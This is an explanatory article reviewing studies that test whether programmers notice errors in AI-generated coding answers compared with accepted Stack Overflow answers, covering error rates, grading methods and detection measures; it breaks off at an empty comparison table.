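# Can programmers detect errors in AI-generated code answers? Evidence from studies that compare chatbot and human answers

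## The question and how it is measured

Through the 2010s, the main public place for programmers to ask for help was Stack Overflow, a website where anyone can post or answer a programming question. Since late 2022, many programmers have instead asked chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which write a reply to whatever the user types. These replies arrive in seconds and usually read well, but they can be wrong. Researchers have studied whether programmers notice the errors. In the most direct experiments, participants see an AI answer and a human answer to the same question, then say which is better and which is mistaken.

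### From Stack Overflow to chatbots

Question counts from Stack Overflow's public database give a rough measure of the move to chatbots. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 207,169 new questions in March 2014, the site's busiest month; 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out; and 969 in September 2026. The totals vary somewhat with the date of the query. For December 2025, Cornelißen reports 4,166 questions, while Futurism's *AI Has Basically Killed Stack Overflow* reports 3,607.

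Chatbots did not cause the whole decline, because the monthly count had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed. Many users blame moderators for closing questions as duplicates, and they also blame a harsh tone towards beginners. But the fall steepened after ChatGPT's release. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites work by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that activity dropped 25% within six months of the release, with the largest losses in posts about the most widely used programming languages. The pattern does not hold for every forum. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) estimates that monthly posts rose 5.1% in Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot could answer directly, with a margin of error that includes no change but excludes a fall of more than 3.4%.

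Programmers' own accounts are consistent with a partial move to AI. Stack Overflow's yearly developer survey (2026) collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries. According to ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026), a Japanese trade report on the results, 70% of respondents use AI agents when they first tackle a technical problem and 83% search online, so many do both. According to a company post quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), 64% of respondents visit the site less often for simple questions, and some developers now use it to check what an AI told them.

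The questions still being asked on Stack Overflow are harder than before. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) estimates that basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before generative AI to about 6.7% some three years later. A sample of recent posts is therefore probably more difficult than the everyday questions that programmers now ask chatbots. If an experiment uses old posts instead, the answers may be in the chatbot's training data.

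OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By 6 December, users had posted thousands of its answers on Stack Overflow and the moderators had banned them, according to Voicebot's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Banned From Coding Q&A Forum Stack Overflow for Wrong Answers* (2022). In a statement quoted in Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*, the moderators wrote that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". Their main concern was that the wrong answers "typically look like they might be good" and take almost no effort to produce. They also complained that people posted such answers "without the expertise or willingness to verify" them.

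The moderators claimed that the chatbot is often wrong and that its errors are hard for readers to see. Counting errors can settle the first claim, but the second has to be tested on people. A week of moderating a flooded website could suggest that the errors are hard to see but could hardly prove it. The moderators' complaint about posters also mixes two failings that an experiment has to separate, since a programmer may pass on a wrong answer because they can't spot the error or because they never checked. Participants in most experiments are told to check, so the results measure how well they can find errors when asked, rather than how diligently they check in everyday work.

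Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated answers began as a temporary measure and was still in force when Futurism wrote about the December 2025 figures. Its official justification has broadened to include reasons that would still apply if chatbots stopped making mistakes. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* summarizes a help document in which Stack Overflow argues that its users expect answers from people, that AI answers cannot reliably cite sources, and that anyone who wants an AI answer can easily get one elsewhere.

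### One question, two answers

An experiment of this kind needs a human answer to compare with the AI's, and Stack Overflow is a convenient source. The person who asked a question can accept one reply, which puts a coloured tick next to it. Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?* defines the tick as meaning that the answer "worked for them personally". The answer need not be perfect, and the asker may leave the tick in place even if somebody posts a better one years later, so an accepted answer can be wrong or out of date. Accepted answers are also a favourable sample of human work, because at least one person has tried each of them and found that it helped, whereas the chatbot's answer is normally its first attempt. A study that compares the two therefore does not show how a chatbot compares with the replies programmers generally get from strangers.

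The basic procedure runs as follows.

1. The researchers choose a question that has an accepted answer and give its text to the chatbot in a fresh session, so that no earlier conversation affects the reply.
2. They work out for themselves whether each answer is right. Their verdict is the ground truth against which they later score the participants, and researchers differ over what should count as a wrong answer.
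3. They set both answers in the same font, layout and code style, and remove any notice of who wrote which. A comparison in which participants do not learn the source is a blind comparison.
4. The participant reads the question and then one of the answers, with chance deciding which comes first. He or she rates it, usually from 1 to 5, for correctness and often for other qualities such as usefulness.
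5. The participant reads the second answer and rates it on the same scales.
6. The participant says which answer he or she prefers, guesses which one came from the AI, and gives a verdict on which answer, if either, is wrong.

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this type, which follows this outline closely. Its twelve programmers could run code and read documentation, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. Details like these can change the results considerably, even when they look minor. A participant who can run the code will catch errors that someone only reading it cannot, and a participant with plenty of time will catch more than one with two minutes. The format of the verdict also matters. Some researchers might ask outright whether an answer is wrong, and others might count every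 answer rated 1 or 2 for correctness as one that the participant called wrong. Raising that cut-off to 3 can increase the number of "detected" errors even though no participant has judged anything differently.

Hiding the source of an answer is also hard. Even when all the answers appear in the same font, participants may recognise an AI's answer by its flawless grammar, tidy introduction and closing summary. If they can usually tell which answer came from the AI, their opinions of AI may affect their ratings even though the answers are unlabelled.

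Because each participant judges both the AI answer and the human answer, this is a within-subject study. Its great advantage is that each person serves as his or her own control. People differ in how generously they rate. Suppose one programmer gives the AI answer 5 and the human answer 4, and a stricter colleague gives the same two answers 3 and 2. They agree completely that the AI answer is one point better. Now suppose that the generous programmer had seen only the AI answer and the strict one only the human answer. The gap would come out as 5 minus 2, or three points, and two of those points would reflect the raters rather than the answers. Roughly, a rating is the sum of how good the answer seems, how lenient the rater is, and chance:

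rating = apparent quality + leniency + chance

Subtracting one person's two ratings from each other cancels that person's leniency and leaves the difference in quality, with some noise. The question's difficulty cancels in much the same way, since both answers address the same question. Leniency would average out in large groups anyway, but a paired study needs far fewer people. It still needs enough programmers, because ten pairs of ratings from one person all reflect the same habits of judgment and are less informative than one pair from each of ten people.

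In a paired experiment, participants judge each answer in the light of the other. If one answer recommends a certain function and the other warns against it, the participant knows that something is wrong before checking any code. Four of the twelve participants told Kabir and colleagues that they had compared the two answers to see which made more sense. A programmer who asks only a chatbot has no such clue, so a paired experiment may well overstate how many errors people catch in ordinary use. The comparison can also distort ratings in the chatbot's favor, because a terse but correct human answer may look thin beside a long, orderly AI answer, although it would have seemed adequate alone. Randomizing the order keeps either source from benefiting systematically from coming first, but it does not remove these effects. The alternative, showing each participant one answer per question, is closer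 to ordinary use but needs more participants.

### Four different outcomes

A paired experiment yields at least four results, and summaries often run them together.

| Outcome | What the participant does | What the researchers must know | Result of pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference share | Chooses one of the two answers | Which answer is the AI's | 50% |
| Rated correctness | Scores each answer, usually from 1 to 5 | Which answer is the AI's | No fixed value |
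| Detection rate | Says which answers are wrong | Which answers are in fact wrong | Depends on how often the participant says "wrong" |
| Source guess | Says which answer came from the AI | Which answer is the AI's | 50% |

The preference share is the percentage of comparisons in which participants choose the AI answer. It reflects every reason a person might like an answer, including accuracy, length, tone and clarity. Rated correctness is narrower because it covers only whether participants think an answer is right, but it is still an opinion. If a participant rates every AI answer 3 and every human answer 4, the averages favour the human answers. This looks like good judgment if the AI is wrong more often, but the participant has not distinguished wrong AI answers from right ones.

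The detection rate, the percentage of wrong answers that participants identify as wrong, is the only measure that directly addresses the moderators' worry about errors that look good. Participants' guesses about the source of an answer are the least relevant measure, because a programmer can recognize a chatbot's style from the first sentence and still believe that its code works. If participants guess the source correctly most of the time, this suggests that the comparison was not very blind, but it does not show whether the content fooled them.

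### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A detection rate is hard to interpret by itself, since anyone can reach 100% by calling every answer wrong. Readers can check for this using three other figures.

- The miss rate is the percentage of wrong answers that participants fail to identify, or 100% minus the detection rate.
- The false alarm rate is the percentage of right answers that participants call wrong.
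- The base rate is the percentage of the answers shown that are in fact wrong.

A programmer who can tell right answers from wrong ones has a higher detection rate than false alarm rate. Someone who calls every answer wrong has a rate of 100% on both measures, and someone who tosses a coin for each answer has about 50% on both, so neither shows any skill. In a paired study, if participants know that exactly one answer in each pair is wrong and must name it, guessing alone gives a detection rate of 50%. A reported rate of 60% would then be barely above chance, whereas the same rate could be respectable for someone who seldom raises a false alarm.

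What these percentages mean in practice depends on the base rate, which is the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose a programmer detects 70% of wrong answers and has a false alarm rate of 20%. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, she catches 35, misses 15 and rejects 10 good ones. Of the 55 answers she accepts, 15 are wrong, or about 27%. If only 10 of 100 answers are wrong, the same programmer, with the same rates, catches 7, misses 3 and rejects 18 good ones. Only 4% of the answers she accepts are then wrong, but 18 of her 25 rejections are mistaken. An experiment in which the AI is usually wrong therefore does not directly measure how many errors programmers would miss with a better model. Careless reviewers can also look accurate when the base rate is low. Someone who approved all 100 answers in the second case without reading them would be right 90% of the time.

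### Why a preference share is not enough

An invented example shows how much the preference share can leave out. Two programmers each compare an AI answer with a human answer for each of the same 100 questions. The AI answer is wrong for 60 questions and the human answer is always right, so the base rate of errors is 60% among the AI answers and 30% among all 200 answers.

Suppose three programmers each compare AI and human answers to the same 100 questions, and 60% of the AI answers are wrong. The first programmer chooses the AI answer 35 times, always when it is right. The second also chooses it 35 times, but at random, so about 21 of those choices will be wrong, give or take two or three. The third chooses it 35 times, always when it is wrong. All three have a preference share of 35%, so we cannot tell from that figure alone whether a programmer tends to prefer correct answers.

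To tell these two programmers apart, researchers have to split the choices by whether the AI answer was right. The first programmer chose the AI answer in 35 of the 40 cases where it was right and in none of the 60 where it was wrong. In the other five cases both answers were right, so choosing the human one did not reduce accuracy. The second programmer chose the AI answer in about 14 of the 40 cases and 21 of the 60, which is 35% of each group.

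Even the split does not quite show that the second programmer missed the errors. People sometimes notice a small mistake in an answer and prefer it anyway, because the explanation is good and the mistake is easy to fix. To check for this, the researchers need to ask the programmer separately whether the answer is wrong.

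## How often AI programming answers are wrong, and how researchers decide

Researchers can check a short function by running it. But a typical answer to a Stack Overflow question mixes code with explanation and advice, so someone has to read it and check the claims. Kabir and colleagues, at Purdue University, did this for 517 ChatGPT answers, and they took the questions for their twelve-person experiment from the same set. They posted the first version of their paper in 2023, so their error rate applies to early ChatGPT, but their procedure is still a good example of how such grading works and where it can go wrong.

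### Grading 517 answers

Kabir and colleagues drew the questions from Stack Overflow's public data of March 2023. They used stratified sampling, taking roughly equal numbers of questions from groups defined by type (conceptual, how-to or debugging), popularity (the most viewed tenth of all questions, the least viewed tenth and a group from the middle) and date (before or after ChatGPT's release). A plain random sample would have contained few very popular or very new questions. But the overall error rate is therefore an average over an artificial mix, which may differ from the questions programmers usually ask.

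For each question, the researchers pasted the title, text and tags into the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, and kept the first reply. Two of them labeled the replies sentence by sentence using a codebook, a list of possible features and faults with definitions. They checked the replies against the accepted answer, official documentation, tutorials and blog posts. Some labels concerned length or completeness. Four marked errors of fact, concept, code or terminology, and the researchers counted an answer as incorrect if it contained even one such error.

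Two people can read the same definition differently, so the authors first graded some answers independently and compared the results. They measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement graders would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters most for rare labels. Two graders who each attach a label to 10% of sentences at random will agree on about 82% of all sentences, mostly because neither has used the label. If two real graders use the label equally often and agree on 90% of sentences, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

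Kabir and colleagues began at about that level, with a kappa of 0.45 on their first 20 answers, so they merged overlapping labels and sharpened the definitions. Kappa rose to 0.79 when they regraded ten of those answers, though by then they had discussed them in detail. After another revision they reached 0.83 on 20 new answers, which is high by the usual conventions. They then divided the remaining answers, and each graded a share alone. The whole process took about 216 person-hours, or 25 minutes per answer.

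The agreement score of 0.83 offers limited reassurance, because it comes from only 20 answers, and one person alone judged more than 450 of the others. The score also combines all 19 labels, including those for repetition and irrelevance, so it does not show how often the two authors agreed on whether an answer was right.

The rule that one error makes an answer incorrect is strict, and long answers are more likely to fail it. If every sentence had an independent 5% chance of containing an error, an answer of 15 sentences would have a 54% chance of failing. Kabir and colleagues noticed that some answers were wrong in most parts while others had only a few bad lines, but both kinds count equally in the headline figure. The rule also affects the detection rate. A programmer might run the code, get the result she wanted and call the answer correct, but if the explanation misuses a term, the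 researchers will record that she missed an error.

### The errors in GPT-3.5's answers

By this standard, 52% of the 517 answers were incorrect. In addition, 77% contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material, 35% were incomplete, and 78% were inconsistent with the accepted human answer in some respect. The researchers did not grade the human answers for correctness in the same way, so the 52% cannot be compared with a human error rate.

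The table shows the share of incorrect answers that contained each kind of error. The shares add up to more than 100% because one answer can contain more than one kind.

| Kind of error | Share of incorrect answers | Example from Kabir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 54% | A user asked how to use public and private access modifiers, and ChatGPT explained the benefits of encapsulation in C++ |
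| Factual | 36% | A claim that a function solves a problem when it does not, or a link to a page that does not exist |
| Code | 28% | A loop that runs only while a number is both below 0 and above 10 |
| Terminology | 12% | The heading "perl" above code written in Python |

Of the code errors, 48% were wrong logic, 39% were wrong uses of a function or library, 11% were incomplete code and 2% were syntax errors, which break the grammar of the programming language. About 75 answers had code errors, so 2% is one or two cases.

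This pattern is bad for readers, because syntax errors are the easiest kind to catch. The compiler, the program that translates code into a form the computer can run, stops at a syntax error and usually reports the line. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) classified 86,726 faulty programs from seven mostly small AI models, but included only programs that failed to compile or crashed, because these failures produce an error message. Recognising a wrong output requires knowing what the program was meant to do.

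An example from *ChatGPT vs LLaMA* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2024) shows how hard an error may be to notice. A user had a list of colour names in Java, each paired with a colour code, and wanted the names whose codes were missing. Meta's LLaMA-2 model wrote a few tidy lines that searched the codes instead of the names, so the result was a list of blanks. The code compiles, runs without an error message and is very close to a correct solution, so a reader would have to follow the logic or inspect the output to see the mistake.

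Conceptual errors can be even harder to detect, because the advice may be sound for a different problem. Kabir and colleagues describe a question about a web page that failed to display its file-upload control. ChatGPT suggested checking file paths and server permissions, which is sensible if an upload fails, but the accepted answer was to add a missing identifier to the page's code. The person who asked would soon see that the control was still missing, but a participant in an experiment doesn't have the broken page to test and may never discover the error.

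AI-written code does not always compile, even though the share of syntax errors is low. Nogueira and colleagues found basic mistakes such as undeclared variables and missing imports, even in code from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. But a programmer who runs the code will usually see these at once.

### Whether the accepted answer is a fair standard

Kabir and colleagues did not count an answer as wrong just because it differed from the accepted one. They judged 78% of the answers inconsistent with the accepted answer but only 52% incorrect, so at least 26% of all the answers must have differed from it and still been right. Counting every difference as an error would have put the error rate at 78%. Almost half of the correct debugging answers reached the same output with different logic or a different library.

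Automating the comparison makes this problem worse. Da Silva and colleagues used software to score the similarity of AI and accepted answers on a scale from −1 to 1. One user wanted to export a fillable PDF form from Power BI, a reporting tool, and the accepted answer was that this is impossible. ChatGPT correctly said the same and suggested alternatives, but its answer scored only 0.10, while the faulty Java answer scored 0.72. The researchers also asked ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 to rate how close the answers were in meaning, and the two models' ratings agreed no better than chance. Both models are now long out of date, but similarity scores have the same problem whichever model is tested.

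Accepted answers can also be out of date. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) estimated that 58.4% of the obsolete answers they studied were probably already obsolete when posted, and found that users had updated only 20.5% of the obsolete answers. This suggests that obsolete answers usually stay that way, though these percentages don't measure how many accepted answers are obsolete. A chatbot that recommends the current method could look wrong when compared with an obsolete accepted answer.

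Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, compared askers' choices with those of outside evaluators. They recruited online workers who had IT jobs and showed them questions with two short answers each, without the writers' names. Up to ten workers chose the better answer to each question, and the researchers gave more weight to confident choices. Across 184 questions, the workers' choice matched the answer the asker had accepted 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for random picking. Acceptance is therefore some but not strong evidence of quality.

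The other 34% are not necessarily mistakes by the asker. The workers had to pick the best answer, and in many pairs both may have been correct. The asker could also try the solutions on the original problem, while the workers had only the text. The workers often disagreed with one another too. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was only 0.30, so their verdict isn't a firm standard either. It seems best to use the accepted answer as Kabir and colleagues did, as one reference among several.

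Mistakes in researchers' labels can make participants look worse than they are. Suppose researchers mark 50 answers as wrong, but five are right. A programmer who judges every answer correctly will appear to have missed five errors, giving her a detection rate of 90%. One bad label has a larger effect in a small experiment. Kabir and colleagues' experiment had only five AI answers marked as wrong, so one bad label would affect a fifth of them.

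### Newer models

The 52% figure describes GPT-3.5's first replies in 2023, not the error rate of AI in 2026. In a small follow-up test, Kabir and colleagues randomly chose 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly and gave them to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. GPT-4 answered 6 correctly and made similar kinds of errors on the other 15.

With so few questions, the true share that GPT-4 could correct might plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 50%. The researchers did not retest the questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, so the result is not an error rate for GPT-4. Some of the six successes may be luck, because ChatGPT can give different replies to the same question and GPT-3.5 might have got a few of them right on a second attempt.

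The error rate depends on the questions as well as the model. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 47% of questions from before ChatGPT's release and 58% of later ones, and on 45% of the most popular questions and 58% of the least popular. Kabir and colleagues suggest that the model did better on topics that its training data covered more. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar effect for two later models, with other AI models doing part of the grading. Average scores were lower on questions asked after the models' training data ended, falling from 6.97 to 5.97 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 6.59 to 5.44 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A new model that does well on old Stack Overflow questions may therefore do worse on newer ones.

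Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to repeating the exercise with recent models in *When LLMs Over-Answer*. They took 363 Stack Overflow questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design circuits, and put each question to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 or Qwen3.5. Engineers then compared each reply with the accepted answer. The reply fully covered the core of the accepted answer in 50.7% of cases, partly covered it in 41.3% and missed it in 7.7%. The 49.0% that fell short is a measure of incomplete coverage, not an error rate, although it is close to 52%. Hu and colleagues warn that the accepted answer may not be the only good solution, so a reply that covers little of it may still be right.

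Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, measured inaccuracy more directly. He studied records of conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a 21,000-line program over several weeks under a user's direction. He split Claude's responses into separate claims, concentrated on the ones a reader would notice most, and had two AI models check a large sample against the program and its history. A person rechecked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the type of claim. Between 21.6% and 23.0% of responses contained at least one inaccuracy, or 29.5% if proposals for changes to the program are included. In one case, Claude wrote that certain functions ran "millions of times", although half a minute earlier it had counted fewer than 300,000 calls to each.

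Leith's rule resembles the one from 2023, since a single inaccuracy fails a response. But the fall from 52% to about 22% is not a trend, because Claude could read the program and run it before replying, whereas GPT-3.5 had only the text of a question. Many of Claude's claims were also simple reports, such as how many tests had passed, and all of its claims came from one project. The breakdown by type of claim is probably more useful. Claude was right in 94.3% of single factual claims, 91.1% of explanations of how existing code worked and 89.3% of diagnoses of a fault. Programmers often ask chatbots for explanations or diagnoses, which were less reliable here than simple facts.

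Other tests give very different figures. *CodeSimpleQA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 1,500 short factual programming questions, using an AI model to compare their replies with reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 67.2 and GPT-4o 50.7. Not all of the missed points are errors, because the scoring has a separate category for replies that neither give the full answer nor contradict it. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and has several successors.

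At the other extreme, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code, lists a score of 95% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for models to fix. The score depends only on whether each fix passes automated tests, so a false explanation of a working fix doesn't lower it. A programmer who asks a question to learn something might care more about the explanation than the code.

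Refusals also make error rates harder to compare. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models for one factual error, inventing software packages that do not exist. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 1.27% of the requests and GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.51%. A refusal can't contain an invented package, so the comparison depends on whether researchers count refusals in the total.

None of these studies applies the 2023 grading to a current model's answers, so they give no current error rate directly comparable to the 52%. If current models do err less often, researchers have to grade more answers to find enough wrong ones for experiments on detection. Finding 50 wrong answers means grading about 96 at an error rate of 52%, but about 227 at 22%. At 25 minutes each, grading 227 answers would take roughly 95 hours.

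## Other direct comparisons of AI and human answers

In the Purdue experiment, the twelve programmers chose GPT-3.5's answer over the human one 35% of the time and overlooked the errors in its wrong answers 39% of the time. The experiment was small, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-3.5 many times. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with a current model. But several other groups have asked programmers, engineers or students to judge AI and human writing about code, and in most cases participants rated the AI's work higher. These studies give little information about missed errors, because the researchers either did not establish which answers were wrong or used answers that were nearly all correct.

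### Circuit designers and recent models

The most recent comparison is the July 2026 study by Hu and colleagues on hardware description languages, mainly Verilog and VHDL. Software simulates a circuit written in one of these languages, then translates it into a hardware design, a step called synthesis. Some code works in simulation but fails in synthesis, so an engineer who tests a chatbot's code in simulation may not discover a fault until late in the project.

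About half of the 363 questions were about debugging. Each question went at random to one of four recent models, including GPT-5.4, and the model received only the question's text. Nineteen engineers with one to three years of experience judged about 19 questions each. They saw the AI answer and the accepted answer in random order and said which was more readable. They also said whether each answer contained redundant solutions or padding, and how much of the accepted answer's core the AI answer covered.

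| Engineers' judgment | AI answer | Accepted human answer |
|---|---|---|
| More readable (6.6% were ties) | 58.3% | 35.1% |
| Contains redundant solutions | 65.7% | 4.4% |
| Contains unnecessary background or summaries | 69.1% | 5.8% |

The engineers found the AI answers wordy but often preferred reading them. Because 58.3% and 69.1% add up to 127.4%, the AI answer must have been both padded and more readable for at least about 27% of the questions.

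Some of the extra material may be useful. In one case, a VHDL program would not compile, and the AI described two mistakes, then printed a corrected program. Software that Hu and colleagues built to trim AI answers deleted the corrected program as redundant, though an engineer might have wanted it. Other extra material makes more work for the reader. An AI judge counted an average of 5.5 separate solutions per answer from GPT-5.4, and a careful engineer would have to check each one or decide which to trust.

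The study does not report a detection rate. Hu and colleagues did not test the code with design tools because many of the human and AI answers were fragments that could not run alone. They measured only how well answers covered the accepted answer, so the 49.0% of AI answers that fell short on this measure were not necessarily wrong.

A label showed the engineers which answer came from the AI, so their opinions of AI may have influenced their judgments of readability. They also did not say which answer they preferred overall, and an engineer could enjoy reading the AI's explanation but use the human's fix.

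Most of the questions were each judged by only one engineer. A second person relabeled a subset and agreed with the first 91.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.84. That figure is an average over all four judgments, and people probably agree more easily on whether an answer offers several solutions than on which answer reads better. When Amendola and colleagues asked several workers to choose the better of two human answers, their agreement was only 0.30 on a similar scale. The 58.3% has a sampling error of about five percentage points either way, and somewhat more because only 19 people made the judgments.

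The paper reports readability and completeness separately, so we can't tell whether the engineers still found the AI answer more readable when it was incomplete. If they did so just as often, readability would be no guide to completeness. The totals are consistent with almost any relationship, since the AI answer could have been both more readable and incomplete for as few as 7% of the questions or as many as 49%. If the two qualities were unrelated, the figure would be about 29%.

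### Java developers who did not know the source

In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), Kabir, Hassan and colleagues ran a blind comparison with 30 Java developers. The first author is at Virginia Tech and is not the Kabir who led the Purdue study. The researchers chose 32 questions from Stack Overflow discussions that programmers had cited in code projects on GitHub. They paired GPT-3.5's answer to each question with the accepted or most popular human answer.

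Two thirds of the developers had only one or two years of Java experience. Each compared ten pairs in 30 to 40 minutes, or three to four minutes per pair, including filling in the form. They could search the web but were told to avoid Stack Overflow and ChatGPT. For each pair, they marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure, compared the two for readability and informativeness, and chose the one they preferred.

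The developers chose the AI answer in 203 of 300 comparisons, a preference share of 68%. They also marked it correct somewhat more often.

| Developers' verdict | AI answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 231 | 206 |
| Unsure | 40 | 69 |
| Incorrect | 29 | 25 |

The researchers had read all the answers and considered none "fundamentally wrong". If they were right, every "incorrect" verdict was a false alarm, and the false alarm rates were 9.7% for the AI answers and 8.3% for the human ones. There is no detection rate, because there were no seriously wrong answers to detect. The developers were more certain about the AI answers, with "unsure" making up 13% of their verdicts, compared with 23% for the human answers. This would be worrying if they were equally certain about wrong AI answers, which the experiment could not test.

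To find out what drove the preferences, the researchers calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Preference for the AI answer had a correlation of 0.73 with how much more informative the developer found it, 0.70 with how much more readable they found it, and only 0.26 with its rated correctness. The researchers concluded that the choice depended mainly on readability and informativeness, not correctness.

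This is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it may seem. It is reasonable to choose the clearer answer when both are right, and correctness can't explain much when it hardly varies. The form of the questions may also have widened the gap, because developers compared the two answers directly for readability, informativeness and preference but judged correctness one answer at a time. A separate test of the difference in correctness within each pair found no significant effect, but it used the same answers, so correctness varied just as little.

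The choice between answers can depend on a programmer's needs. One user wanted a Java program to read and write the Windows registry, a database of system settings. ChatGPT gave two short pieces of code that relied on an outside library. The most popular human answer had 386 lines and little explanation, but needed no outside library. The researchers preferred ChatGPT's answer because it was clearer and more concise, although a programmer who could not add a library would have good reason to choose the human answer.

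In another case, the developers may have overlooked a real weakness. The user wanted faster or simpler code, and the researchers were "very confident" that the human solution was more efficient, but it did not win a majority of the developers. A slower solution is not necessarily wrong, but efficiency is hard to judge in a few minutes of reading.

### Students rating explanations of code

*Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models* (Leinonen, Sarsa and colleagues, 2023) had many more participants but a simpler task. First-year programming students at the University of Auckland wrote explanations of three short functions, such as one that finds the largest number in a list. Two weeks later, 954 students each rated four explanations drawn at random from a pool of 54, half written by students and half by OpenAI's GPT-3.

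On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI explanations averaged 4.12 for being easy to understand, compared with 3.75 for the students' explanations, and 4.0 for accuracy, compared with 3.78. The difference in accuracy is statistically clear but small. If we picked one explanation of each kind at random, the AI's would have the higher accuracy rating about 56% of the time, with ties split evenly. The AI and student explanations were about equally long on average, so length does not explain the result.

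The students rated the accuracy of the explanations, and the researchers did not check those ratings against their own judgment. Some of the ratings seem to reflect detail more than truth. GPT-3's lowest-rated explanation of the function that finds the largest number was "This code snippet returns the largest value in an array of integers." This is entirely correct, but it scored 3.7 for accuracy, while a step-by-step GPT-3 explanation of the same function scored 4.5. The lowest-rated student explanation, "to find the largest value within the array", said almost the same thing and scored 3.3. The students may have marked short explanations down as incomplete summaries, which is a fair reading of the question, but in that case the scores measure more than whether a statement is true.

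The paper does not say whether the students knew which explanations came from the AI. They might have noticed a pattern even without labels, because all of GPT-3's explanations opened with nearly the same words. The human explanations came from other beginners, and Leinonen and colleagues think more advanced students or teachers could probably have written better explanations than GPT-3. All the code was correct, so the students had no bugs to find.

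### Less favourable and mixed results

Some comparisons favour human answers. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* that human answers to programming questions scored 10% higher overall than ChatGPT's, although the two sets were similar in meaning.

In *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2024) asked 14 professionals who worked with Python and JavaScript to compare human and GPT-3 answers. The human answers were favoured by 57% for accuracy and examples, while 65% favoured GPT-3's for readability, conciseness and explanation. Each participant makes up 7% of the group, so neither majority is secure. The split is plausible, though, and a single question about overall preference would not have shown it.

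Programmers can also approve of a tool when nothing has checked its answers for correctness. Bappon, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback*, built a tool that revises Stack Overflow answers in line with readers' comments. They surveyed 58 practitioners, who rated the revised answers for coverage, clarity and relevance, and 84.5% said they would adopt or recommend the tool. But the researchers had instructed the AI not to evaluate technical correctness and to make a requested change even if it looked wrong. That is a sensible way to test whether an AI can follow feedback, but it means a reader's mistaken comment could introduce an error into a good answer.

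### Results of the work instead of opinions

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Which is a better programming assistant?*, compared how well students completed programming tasks with ChatGPT and with Stack Overflow. They gave 44 students a one-hour limit and allowed 23 to use ChatGPT and 21 to use Stack Overflow. They scored the finished code out of 100, mostly by running tests or counting the bugs fixed.

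The ChatGPT group did far better than the Stack Overflow group on algorithm problems (averaging 38.7 against 5.0) and on a task that required an unfamiliar library (56.2 against 27.4). The Stack Overflow group did better at debugging (84.2 against 65.9). But only three to five students from each group attempted any one task, so each student's score had a large effect on the group's average. Without one ChatGPT user's score of 0 on a debugging task, the ChatGPT group's debugging average would rise to 77.5, closing more than half of the gap.

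The students' opinions did not follow this pattern, as ChatGPT users rated their tool 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, while Stack Overflow users rated theirs 2.5. Wrong or outdated answers were by far the most common complaint about ChatGPT, with 25 mentions, so its users had evidently noticed errors and still found it helpful. Each student rated only one tool, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups.

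Finding and fixing the errors seems to have taken a while. On the easiest algorithm problem, ChatGPT users first ran a program after 22 minutes on average but did not pass a test until about 46 minutes. One of them had a running program in under six minutes, then spent the rest of the hour trying to get it to pass. Every ChatGPT user produced code that ran, though much of it failed at least some of the tests. Of the 21 Stack Overflow users, 15 produced code that ran.

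In an older experiment, from 2020, Stapleton and colleagues found that participants performed significantly better with human-written summaries of code than with machine-written ones, according to *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (Figl, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025). The machine summaries predate ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But the experiment's design is useful because it tests what readers can do with an explanation, not only whether they like it.

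### Why the results differ

The table compares the main studies.

| Study | Participants | AI model | Source hidden? | What participants judged | Ground truth for errors | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
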